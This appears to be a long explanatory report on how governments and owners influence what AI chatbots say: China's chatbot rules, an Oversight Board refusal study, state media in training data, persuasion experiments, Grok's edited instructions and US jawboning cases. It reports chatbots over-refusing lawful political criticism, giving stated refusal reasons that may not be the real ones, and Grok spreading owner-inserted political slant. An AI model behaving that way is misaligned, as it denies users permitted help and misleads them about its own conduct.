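A hosted AI model suits a government that prefers to control gatekeepers. The provider is an intermediary, as Weibo and WeChat are between Chinese writers and readers, so a state that can hold the provider liable doesn't need to pursue individuals. China already regulates chatbots this way. Jurisdiction limits this control too, but a government that can't give orders to a foreign provider can still block its chatbot, as Beijing blocked the *New York Times*.

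Friction could also limit how much open weights weaken incumbents. If 3% of Chinese internet users paid for a VPN that took a minute to set up, the share who will install and run a model at home to avoid a censored chatbot may well be small. Publishing the weights is like handing out the free VPN subscription, and somebody would still have to give people a reason to use them. Open models do have one advantage over VPNs, because someone who uses an uncensored model for homework already has it open when a political question occurs to them, whereas a student with a VPN had to visit a news site on purpose.

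Internet traffic passes through masts, cables and licensed companies on a country's territory every time someone goes online, whereas a downloaded model has to cross the border only once. The largest open models are slow and conspicuous to download, but one small enough for a laptop fits on a memory stick, and people can copy it from hand to hand. Once the model is on someone's computer, using it creates no traffic for a firewall to inspect, and it can keep working during an internet shutdown.

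But it can't deliver fresh news or carry messages between people, which made the internet dangerous to incumbents. The 3G study traces the fall in approval largely to fresh news of real corruption, and a model cut off from the network has no information about events after its training. It would help the woman write a clear complaint about the road contract, but not learn that the mayor had signed another one last week. To reach her neighbours, she would still have to print the complaint and knock on doors, or use the network, where King's studies found that Chinese censors worked hardest to remove posts that could bring people together.

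## Do governments already shape what chatbots say?

China's government requires chatbot providers to keep their products in line with official policy. Chatbots from American companies also give answers that suit governments, though those governments are not known to have asked for them. Some of these answers may come from providers avoiding trouble, and some come from models training on text that states have put online. The fact that a few companies run the best models matters much more in some cases than in others.

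### What a Chinese provider must show before launch

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Under the law, a provider counts as the producer of whatever its chatbot writes. It must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out illegal content, including content that harms the nation's image or incites people to overthrow the state. If the chatbot produces such content, the provider must stop it, correct the model with further training and report the matter to the authorities. The provider must also keep records of users who do something illegal with the chatbot and report them, which gives officials a way to learn what people ask.

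A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an official filing. National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set out what the assessment should cover. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) then turned most of it into a national standard, in force since November 1, 2025. A provider that follows the standard's suggested method does the following:

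- It rejects any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then checks at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must be clean.
- It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, starting with subversion of state power, and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
- It puts 300 questions to the model that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 285.
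- It puts another 300 questions to the model that the model should answer, and the model may refuse at most 15.

Because of the last test, a provider can't pass by having its chatbot refuse everything political. The chatbot must answer some questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs" without straying into any of the 31 risks. The 2024 document also barred providers from training on information that China's cybersecurity rules block, which extends the Great Firewall to training data.

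It is harder to tell how strictly officials apply these requirements. The 90% pass rate is in the main text of the national standard, but most of the other numbers are in an appendix labelled as reference material. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely. Companies do take the test seriously enough to pay for help. Woo, of the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that specialised agencies now help them get through the 2,000 questions.

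By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, and local regulators had registered another 435 apps or features that run on a filed model, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). China's hundreds of chatbot services all face the same rules, so its censorship of chatbots doesn't depend on having few providers. However, the rules do use the underlying models as a chokepoint. Under the 2024 document, a company that builds on somebody else's model has to choose one that has completed the filing, so officials influence every app built on a model by vetting that model.

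Companies also adjust before a rule takes effect. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were withdrawing user-created characters from their chatbots days before new rules on humanlike AI took effect on July 15.

Running a model on one's own device doesn't always avoid these controls. When a Chinese provider supplies a model that runs on a phone, the national standard requires a keyword filter on the phone and safety logs that the phone can upload once it connects to a network. The provider still controls the software around the model. Someone who downloads only the weights and runs them with software they choose has no such filter, and the filing rules, which cover public services, don't apply to them.

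### How Chinese chatbots answer

Outside testers have found roughly what one would expect from the rules. *Controlling information in the age of AI* put the same questions to three Chinese chatbots, using accounts with the location set to New York and the language to simplified Chinese. All three kept strictly to Beijing's official narratives, above all on the political system, ideology and territorial claims. In January 2025, the software-testing company Promptfoo gave DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 prompts on sensitive subjects and counted 1,156 refusals, or 85%. The testers chose subjects they expected DeepSeek to avoid, so that figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary users get a refusal.

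American officials have also tested Chinese models. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, based on a memo seen by Reuters, reports that State and Commerce Department staff asked the models standard lists of questions in Chinese and English and scored how closely the answers followed the Communist Party's line. The officials have an obvious interest in finding bias in a rival's products.

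### Refusals to criticise repressive governments

The Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over what Meta removes from Facebook and Instagram, put the same questions to American and Chinese models. Its money comes from a trust that Meta funds, and one of the models it tested was Meta's. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), published in July, staff tested ten models in March:

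- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4
- Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash
- OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini
- DeepSeek's R1 and V3
- xAI's Grok 4 Fast
- Meta's Llama 4 Maverick

They chose five countries that actively punish criticism of those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each they picked four targets: a high office, a named person, an institution and the government as a whole.

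Staff gave each model seven prompts about each target. Two were requests for criticism, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were yes-or-no questions about whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether to support it. The last two were requests for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting that violence. Staff sent each prompt five times, for a total of 14,000 requests, and got 13,524 usable replies.

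All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, and the models ran on cloud servers mainly in the United States. Staff also switched off the cloud companies' content filters. No law in Thailand or Saudi Arabia applied to the person asking, so any difference between countries had to come from the model.

The models refused 34% of requests for a critical flyer or limerick about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive countries, with a plausible range from about 3 to 27. The range is wide partly because the study covered only ten countries. When asked for yes-or-no opinions, the models refused 41% of requests for both groups, and they refused nearly all requests involving violence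 regardless of the country.

The averages conceal a very wide spread between models:

| Model | Weights | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Hosted | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Hosted | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Hosted | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hosted | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 4% | 30% |
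| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Hosted | 16% | 59% |

These figures come from the report's text. A breakdown elsewhere in the report gives different figures for several models, apparently because of mislabelled rows, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes stating that it didn't write such material about any political leader. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the King of Thailand and cited Thailand's lèse-majesté law, which makes insulting the monarch a crime. The Board points out that a model's stated reason for refusing isn't a reliable guide to the actual reason. Users don't know that, and may well believe a chatbot's claim that it never criticises leaders.

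The Board concludes that restrictive laws are in effect limiting people they don't apply to, such as demonstrators in Brisbane who want a leaflet about Saudi Arabia. It calls this a possible case of censorship by proxy but says it can't determine the cause. The models may have learned this behavior from their training data, or their developers may have trained them to avoid legal or political trouble or added deliberate restrictions. The cause may also be a mixture of these.

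Two of the Board's own results are evidence against the simple explanation that companies defer to governments. Taiwan has strong protection for free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests to criticize Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive countries. Taiwan is not repressive, but it is a sensitive subject, which suggests that the models react partly to controversy. And when models advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57% of the answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. Warning someone in Cambodia that they could go to prison for protesting is sound advice.

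This kind of suppression is weaker when people have a choice of models. Two of the ten models never refused to write the criticism, so a user turned down by one chatbot can get the flyer from another, if she realises that others might not refuse. Counting companies would miss some of this choice, because Google made both a model that never refused and one that refused 30% of requests about restrictive countries. A user has less choice in a product built on one model, because she may not know which model it is.

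Open weights made no clear difference to how often models refused requests about restrictive countries. The three open-weight models refused about 32% of these requests on average, which implies roughly 35% for the seven hosted ones. The open-weight models refused only about 4% of requests to criticise governments that permit criticism, compared with 18% for the hosted models, so their refusal rates differed more between the two groups of countries.

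DeepSeek's models show that a developer's choices can still shape a model's answers when another company hosts it. V3 and R1 were tested on Google's cloud, outside the control of any Chinese company. On yes-or-no questions about China's leaders and institutions, all 60 of V3's answers and 84% of R1's were favourable. On Turkey, only 2% of R1's answers were favourable. These results don't show whether users could train the slant out of a downloaded copy.

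### State media in the training data

A government can also influence a model whose developer it has never dealt with. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traces how this happens. Margaret Roberts, a co-author, developed the idea that Chinese censorship works by friction, which means making information harder to get, and the paper extends this idea to AI. AI companies collect whatever text is easy to get, and governments publish theirs for free while many independent newspapers are behind a paywall.

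The team collected two sets of text that the Chinese state had written or selected. The first was 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and the second was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset of web pages like those developers use to train language models. Of its 189 million documents, 3.1 million shared long runs of words with the state's text.

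The matching documents made up only 1.64% of the total, but that is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Just 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were spread across the web, so a developer couldn't remove the material simply by leaving out official sites.

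Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text commercial models were trained on. To test this indirectly, the team gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. Their training data therefore probably included state media text.

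To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. Fortune (2026) reports that they chose it because it had been trained on little or no Chinese state media. They trained one copy on articles the state had scripted, another on other articles in state-controlled papers on the same subjects and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. They then asked each copy, in Chinese, 144 questions about China's government and counted how often its answer was more favourable than the original model's. A rate of 50% would mean the extra training had changed nothing.

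The copy retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two copies also became more favourable, but less so. This difference matters because Chinese text in general might be kinder to China. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy that reflected "people's democracy", the Communist Party's phrase.

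If commercial models learned from the same material, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The team put 70 political questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers into one language and hid which language each question had been asked in. Nine research assistants picked the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as chance would predict.

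With a language model as the judge, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The result was similar for real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. These models are old, but the team reports that its main audit results held for the newest models at the time of publication.

Finally, the team looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. In countries with little media freedom, models answered questions about the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. In countries with a free press, the gap disappeared or slightly reversed. This is a correlation, and countries with and without a free press differ in many other ways. Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results have other possible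 explanations, and they base their argument on all six studies together.

The researchers believe the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional". This is a judgement, since none of the six studies could have detected a plan to influence models, but it is plausible because Chinese propaganda was aimed at Chinese readers long before chatbots existed. The researchers worry that governments now have a reason to write for the models as well.

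The number of providers hardly matters here. Companies that collect the same web pages will pick up the same slant, so thirty providers may all have it. Publishing the weights doesn't remove the slant, but publishing the training data would help, because other researchers could then search it as this team searched CulturaX. Fortune notes that the retraining experiment was impossible on OpenAI's or Anthropic's systems, whose training is largely private.

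People whose language is used mainly in one country and has little text online are probably the most exposed. If the woman with the road contract lives in such a country, and its newspapers print what the ruling party sends them, a chatbot may describe her government more favorably in her own language than in English, even if no official has contacted the provider. She could notice the difference only if she reads English and thinks to compare the answers.

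### How far a conversation can move an opinion

A slanted answer matters politically only if it changes what people think. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest test of this so far. Its three experiments tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. In most cases, a person talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, then rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The model's effect is the difference between these ratings and those of people who had no such conversation.

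Talking with a model shifted people's views 41% to 52% more than reading a short message written by the same model, depending on the model. Combining every technique the researchers had found useful shifted views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In the experiment that followed people up, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained a month later.

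Some of the features people fear most did little to make the models more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to a person's background and views added less than one point, and training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to load its arguments with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

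Other experiments have used real elections and models whose leaning was undisclosed. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before votes in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of television advertisements in earlier American elections. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues gave Democrats and Republicans chatbots that leaned left, leaned right or were neutral. People shifted towards the chatbot's leaning even when their own party leaned the other way.

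The experiments measured these effects in people who had agreed to a conversation about politics and answered questions straight afterwards. An incumbent would have to get millions of citizens to have such conversations, and the opposition could use the same technique. The effect on an election would probably be much smaller than the experiments suggest, though a small effect could decide a close one.

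Making a chatbot persuasive doesn't require concentrated control of AI. Hackenburg and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, until it was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A ruling party or its opponents could do the same without asking any provider, but the model wouldn't come with an audience. The companies behind the most popular chatbots already have one, because people ask those chatbots about politics every day and have no reason to think they are talking to a campaigner.

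### When the owner changes the answers

The best-documented interference with a chatbot's politics came from inside a company. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject on which Musk had often posted. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions that morning that directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. Waight and colleagues cite this admission as an example of direct control over a model's output.

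It was the second such episode that year. In February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval. In July, after the company told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, the chatbot praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and removed the instruction.

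Nobody has shown that a government asked for any of these changes. But in both February and May, Musk was a senior figure in the Trump administration as well as the owner of a chatbot. The February instruction, which one employee added in a single edit, shielded both Musk and the president from criticism, as an incumbent who had gained control of an AI provider would want.

This depends on concentration more than anything else described here, because one edit reached every Grok user but would not have changed a downloaded copy of a model. Competition also helped, because Grok's users could see that other chatbots were not bringing up South Africa.

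Clumsiness helped more, because Grok raised the subject in replies about baseball and people noticed within hours. After the May episode, xAI began to publish Grok's standing instructions, so outsiders can now spot changes to them. But publishing them doesn't reveal fine-tuning, which can alter a model's politics without changing those instructions.

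## Can officials press AI companies without passing a law?

Chinese law lets officials decide what a chatbot may say. In the United States, the First Amendment, which protects free speech, denies officials most of that power. An American official who dislikes a chatbot's answers usually has to rely on requests and threats, a practice called jawboning. Coercive jawboning is illegal, but a company may give in to it even if it would win in court.

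### Why companies give in

In *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026), the legal scholar Genevieve Lakier contrasts two pressure campaigns. In 1962 President Kennedy threatened steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to keep their prices down. The companies gave in, but within a year they had all raised prices again. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio stations, warned them about songs that promoted drugs, and a few weeks later its staff sent out a list of 22 songs. Stations across the country dropped those songs, and some stopped playing certain artists altogether.

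Steelmakers lost a lot of money by selling steel cheaply. A radio station loses almost nothing by dropping 22 songs, but losing its licence could ruin it. Lakier argues that most businesses that carry other people's speech likewise have much less to lose by complying than by refusing.

AI providers are probably vulnerable to informal pressure from officials too. Suppose that toning down one answer about a president would cost a provider $10,000 in lost customers, while an investigation would cost it $2 million in legal fees and staff time, even if the provider won. If the provider sees a 5% chance that the official will investigate, the expected cost of refusing is $100,000, ten times the cost of giving in.

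Some requests from officials are harmless or useful. An official may know that a news story would expose an intelligence source, and voters may want their representatives to criticise powerful companies. Courts therefore have to separate persuasion, which is legal, from coercion.

### From Bantam Books to Murthy

The Supreme Court first drew this line in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). In the 1950s many Americans blamed teenage crime on lurid books and comics. The First Amendment protected most of these, so police and state commissions sent booksellers lists of titles they considered unfit. Booksellers nearly always complied. Rhode Island's commission could only investigate and recommend prosecutions, but the Court held that it was running a system of informal censorship that violated the First Amendment. The Court also let publishers sue over the pressure on booksellers, because publishers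 had the strongest financial reason to sue.

The Court took no other case of this kind for six decades, and lower courts disagreed about how serious a threat had to be. Volokh (2025), a law professor, gave a Senate committee examples of rulings that went each way. In 1980 a New York City welfare official asked department stores not to sell a board game that mocked people on benefits. An appeals court allowed this because the official had made no threat. In a 2003 case, Staten Island's borough president had complained to a billboard company about an anti-gay billboard. His letter mentioned the "substantial economic benefits" the company drew from the borough and asked it to contact his legal counsel. The same appeals court held that a jury could find an implicit threat.

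In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused a New York financial regulator of pressing banks and insurers to cut ties with it because of its politics. The Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce a private company into suppressing speech that the officials couldn't suppress themselves, and that the NRA could sue. Lakier reads the decision as an absolute rule that officials break the law by trying to coerce a company, even if the threat is mild or doesn't work. Under this rule, promising favours counts as well as making threats. But Lakier warns that lower courts may read the decision more narrowly.

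*Murthy v. Missouri*, from the same year, could have applied this rule to the internet. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. An appeals court found that officials had probably coerced the platforms. One official had described removing bad information as among the "easy, low-bar things" a platform could do to satisfy the White House.

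The Supreme Court reversed this decision by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing. To have standing, plaintiffs must show an injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court can remedy. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts, and most of the plaintiffs couldn't link the removal of a particular post to anything an official had said. The Court did not rule on whether the pressure was lawful.

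The Biden-era campaign also seems to have worked less well than earlier ones. Lakier notes that platforms rejected many of the government's requests and suggests that the platforms' size and power may explain why. If so, a few large AI providers might resist officials better than many small ones, which would be evidence against the view that concentration helps incumbents.

### How the Missouri case ended

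The case went back to the lower court. After Donald Trump took office in January 2025, the government stopped defending the Biden administration's conduct. Two of the plaintiffs, Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, left the case because they had taken government jobs. Bhattacharya had become head of an agency they were suing.

The two sides settled in March 2026. Judge Terry Doughty approved the settlement the same week, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* forbids the Surgeon General, a public health agency and a cybersecurity agency from threatening platforms with punishment for carrying the plaintiffs' lawful posts. It lasts ten years and covers Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. The ban doesn't apply to the White House or the FBI, and it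 doesn't protect anyone else's posts or cover AI companies. If an agency breaks it, the court can only order the agency to retract what it said.

The Justice Department presented the settlement as a victory for free speech, citing the district court's finding that officials had probably caused platforms to remove some of the plaintiffs (Justice Department, 2026). But the Supreme Court had said that many of that court's findings appeared to be clearly wrong. In *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, DiResta (2026) points out that no court found that the Biden administration had censored anyone, and that the decree is explicitly not an admission. Opponents who settle usually each give something up, but here the defendant wanted the plaintiffs' account on the record.

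### Why so few of these cases succeed

Companies under pressure rarely go to court. Lakier explains that the officials who press them can often block a merger, audit their taxes or open an investigation. The insurers and banks in the NRA's case didn't sue. When an Illinois sheriff pushed credit card companies to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site, the card companies didn't sue either, so Backpage sued instead.

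People whose speech has disappeared often don't know that an official was involved. The NRA could make some of its allegations only because a confidential source helped it. Courts have dismissed many recent cases before the plaintiffs could demand documents that might have proved their claims.

*Murthy* made it harder still to challenge this kind of pressure in court. People whose posts a platform removed must now show that government pressure caused the removal, and to get a court order against the officials, they must also show that the pressure is likely to continue. A company that officials threaten directly doesn't have to prove that the threat changed its behaviour, but it is the least likely to sue. Congress lets people claim damages from state officials who violate their free speech rights, but not from federal officials.

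These obstacles are probably greater for chatbots. Someone whose post is deleted by a platform may notice, but no outside author loses anything when a provider tones down a chatbot's answers. Lakier sees a similar problem when officials press a company to promote speech they like, because only the company is likely to be able to sue. The woman with the road contract might get a vaguer answer about her mayor because an official had complained to the provider. To challenge this, she would have to find out about the complaint and prove that it had changed the answer.

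### Missouri's letters about a ranking

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, saying that their chatbots had ranked Trump last among the last five presidents on antisemitism. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reported that Bailey was threatening the companies with a claim of deceptive business practices because they had advertised their chatbots as sources of undistorted facts. Platformer's writer disclosed that his partner works at Anthropic, which received no letter. Bailey also demanded "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking information, which could cover almost everything about how the companies train their models.

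*Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, an article from the free-speech organisation FIRE, says that Bailey called the ranking objectively wrong. He cited Trump's decision to move the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives. These facts are relevant, but a ranking is a judgement, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about it.

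Lakier told Platformer that an attorney general may enforce consumer law but may not threaten to enforce it to change how a chatbot ranks a president. Bailey should have known this argument, because he had represented Missouri in its case against the Biden administration. When Platformer reported on the dispute, he had not sent xAI a letter, although its chatbot Grok had recently been calling itself "MechaHitler".

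FIRE reports that no lawsuit followed, but Bailey may not have needed one. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that winning in court is often not the main goal of such letters. Documents might contain emails mocking conservatives that an official can use to embarrass a company into changing its policies. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or didn't respond.

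### The government as a customer

Later that month Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets conditions on the language models that federal agencies buy. Its list of objectionable ideas includes critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism, according to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign for free expression online. The order also states that the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private market. Vendors can meet its requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing a model's standing instructions. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put the order's principles into their language model contracts.

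The three groups accept that the order may be legal, because the government can generally choose what it buys. A company that dislikes the conditions can turn down the sale, but the sales can be large. In July 2025, according to Platformer, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. A provider that wants this business might find it cheaper to train one model that satisfies the government than to keep a separate one for the public. In that case, a purchasing rule would change the answers the public gets too.

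### The Federal Trade Commission's theory of accuracy

A year later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy that would apply to private customers too. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Commission reasons that AI companies have spent years marketing their products as tools that give the best answer they can, so a company that steers a model away from a correct answer without telling users may be deceiving them. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that this could include training a chatbot to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups.

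The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that a company can't excuse such steering by pointing to a state law like Colorado's AI law. A company may be able to avoid liability by telling users truthfully what its model is designed to achieve. The FTC voted 2–0 to publish the proposal and invited comments until July 31, 2026.

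The Commission has a point about secret steering. Grok's users, for example, had good reason to want to know that its instructions once shielded Elon Musk and Trump from criticism.

In their comments, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that no neutral model exists for a company to depart from. A newly trained model only continues text. Its developer makes it a useful assistant by choosing which answers to reward, and these choices reflect human values. If the Commission decided which models are accurate, it would therefore be deciding which viewpoints are acceptable. The groups compare this to an agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial policies or print a disclaimer. They also note that the Commission's examples of distortion, such as correcting "historical injustices" or pursuing "so-called 'equity'", all come from one side of politics. A future Commission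 could use the same power against a model's answers on climate change or vaccines.

They also doubt that the Commission has the legal authority. A policy statement doesn't have the force of law, and the Commission's earlier AI cases concerned false claims about what a product could do, such as replace a lawyer. Colorado's law covers systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit, and doesn't dictate what chatbots say.

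A policy that would fail in court can still change what companies do. The Commission concedes that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw", and a company that can't tell what counts as bias has a reason to avoid anything that might. An investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. The groups expect the Commission to enforce the policy unevenly, noting that the government never acted against xAI over Grok but ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

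Industry concentration would matter less to the proposal than to Bailey's letters. Bailey had to write to each company separately, whereas the Commission's policy would apply to every provider it regulates, however many there are.

The two sides are closer on disclosure than on anything else. The three groups think a law requiring companies to publish a model's standing instructions might be constitutional, and they cite a study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about those instructions. But they oppose making companies declare that they have put ideology ahead of accuracy.

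### Accusations against both parties

Democrats and Republicans have both faced accusations of jawboning. Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026) describes the Biden-era push to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election alongside the Trump administration's pressure over the television host Jimmy Kimmel. In 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr suggested that broadcasters should act against Kimmel and said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." Volokh told senators that Carr's remarks may have violated the First Amendment.

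Both administrations have also faced complaints about pressure on AI companies. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether Biden officials had pushed them to censor their AI products. Lakier thinks no earlier administration has used financial and regulatory threats against private businesses as aggressively as the current one.

### Has any company changed its answers?

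Platformer, FIRE and the three groups don't document any case of an AI company changing its chatbot's answers because American officials pressed it. FIRE writes that Bailey's letter "no doubt" put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise its outputs, but offers no evidence that OpenAI revised them.

The evidence about social media is more suggestive. Platformer lists several changes that followed complaints from conservative politicians. For example, Meta stopped fact-checking political speech, and YouTube stopped removing false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election. But the companies may have wanted to make these changes anyway, for instance to save money. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not overcome the same difficulty.

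The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that companies have resisted, because a company that gave in would have little reason to announce it. The best proof would be internal company records, such as an official's demand, emails discussing it, and a dated change to the model's instructions or training. Leaks, lawsuits or subpoenas could reveal these records.

Researchers could also look for changes from the outside, using the same kind of comparison that economists used to study 3G. Suppose they had asked every major chatbot Bailey's question 100 times a week throughout 2025, and before July each chatbot put Trump last in 80 of every 100 answers. Suppose this then fell to 50 for chatbots whose companies had received letters and 75 for the others. The letters could then explain about 25 points of the change.

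This comparison could still be misleading. The four companies might have updated their models that summer for unrelated reasons. Companies that received no letter might also have read about the dispute and adjusted their chatbots, which would make the effect look too small. Researchers could still run the test on an open-weight model, since a copy saved before the letters would give its old answers, but not on a hosted model that its provider has since changed or withdrawn.

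A bill before the Senate, the JAWBONE Act, would create some of the missing records. It would set up a system for disclosing officials' communications with platforms, broadcasters and AI providers about users' speech (McKinney, *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure*, 2026). It would also let people sue officials who coerce these companies, or try to, over lawful speech. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the bill, and the Senate Commerce Committee passed it on September 16, 2026 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning*, 2026).

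The bill would address the secrecy that Lakier describes, but companies would still have the same reasons not to sue the officials who regulate them. It also applies only to federal officials, so it would not require a state attorney general to disclose letters like Bailey's.

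## Can a government compel or switch off an AI provider?

Jawboning usually happens in private, so outsiders struggle to prove it. In 2026 the US government also used formal powers against an AI company, and the lawsuits that followed documented much of what happened. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company shut them down for everyone. An executive order that month also dealt with government review of new models before release.

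### Two limits in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the company was one of four that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one. It let them analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

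In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its limits on the use of Claude with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the resulting lawsuits. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, did not want any supplier to have a veto over lawful operations. On January 9, 2026, he told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

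Hegseth had a reasonable point, since voters choose the president but not Anthropic's managers. But the Pentagon could buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

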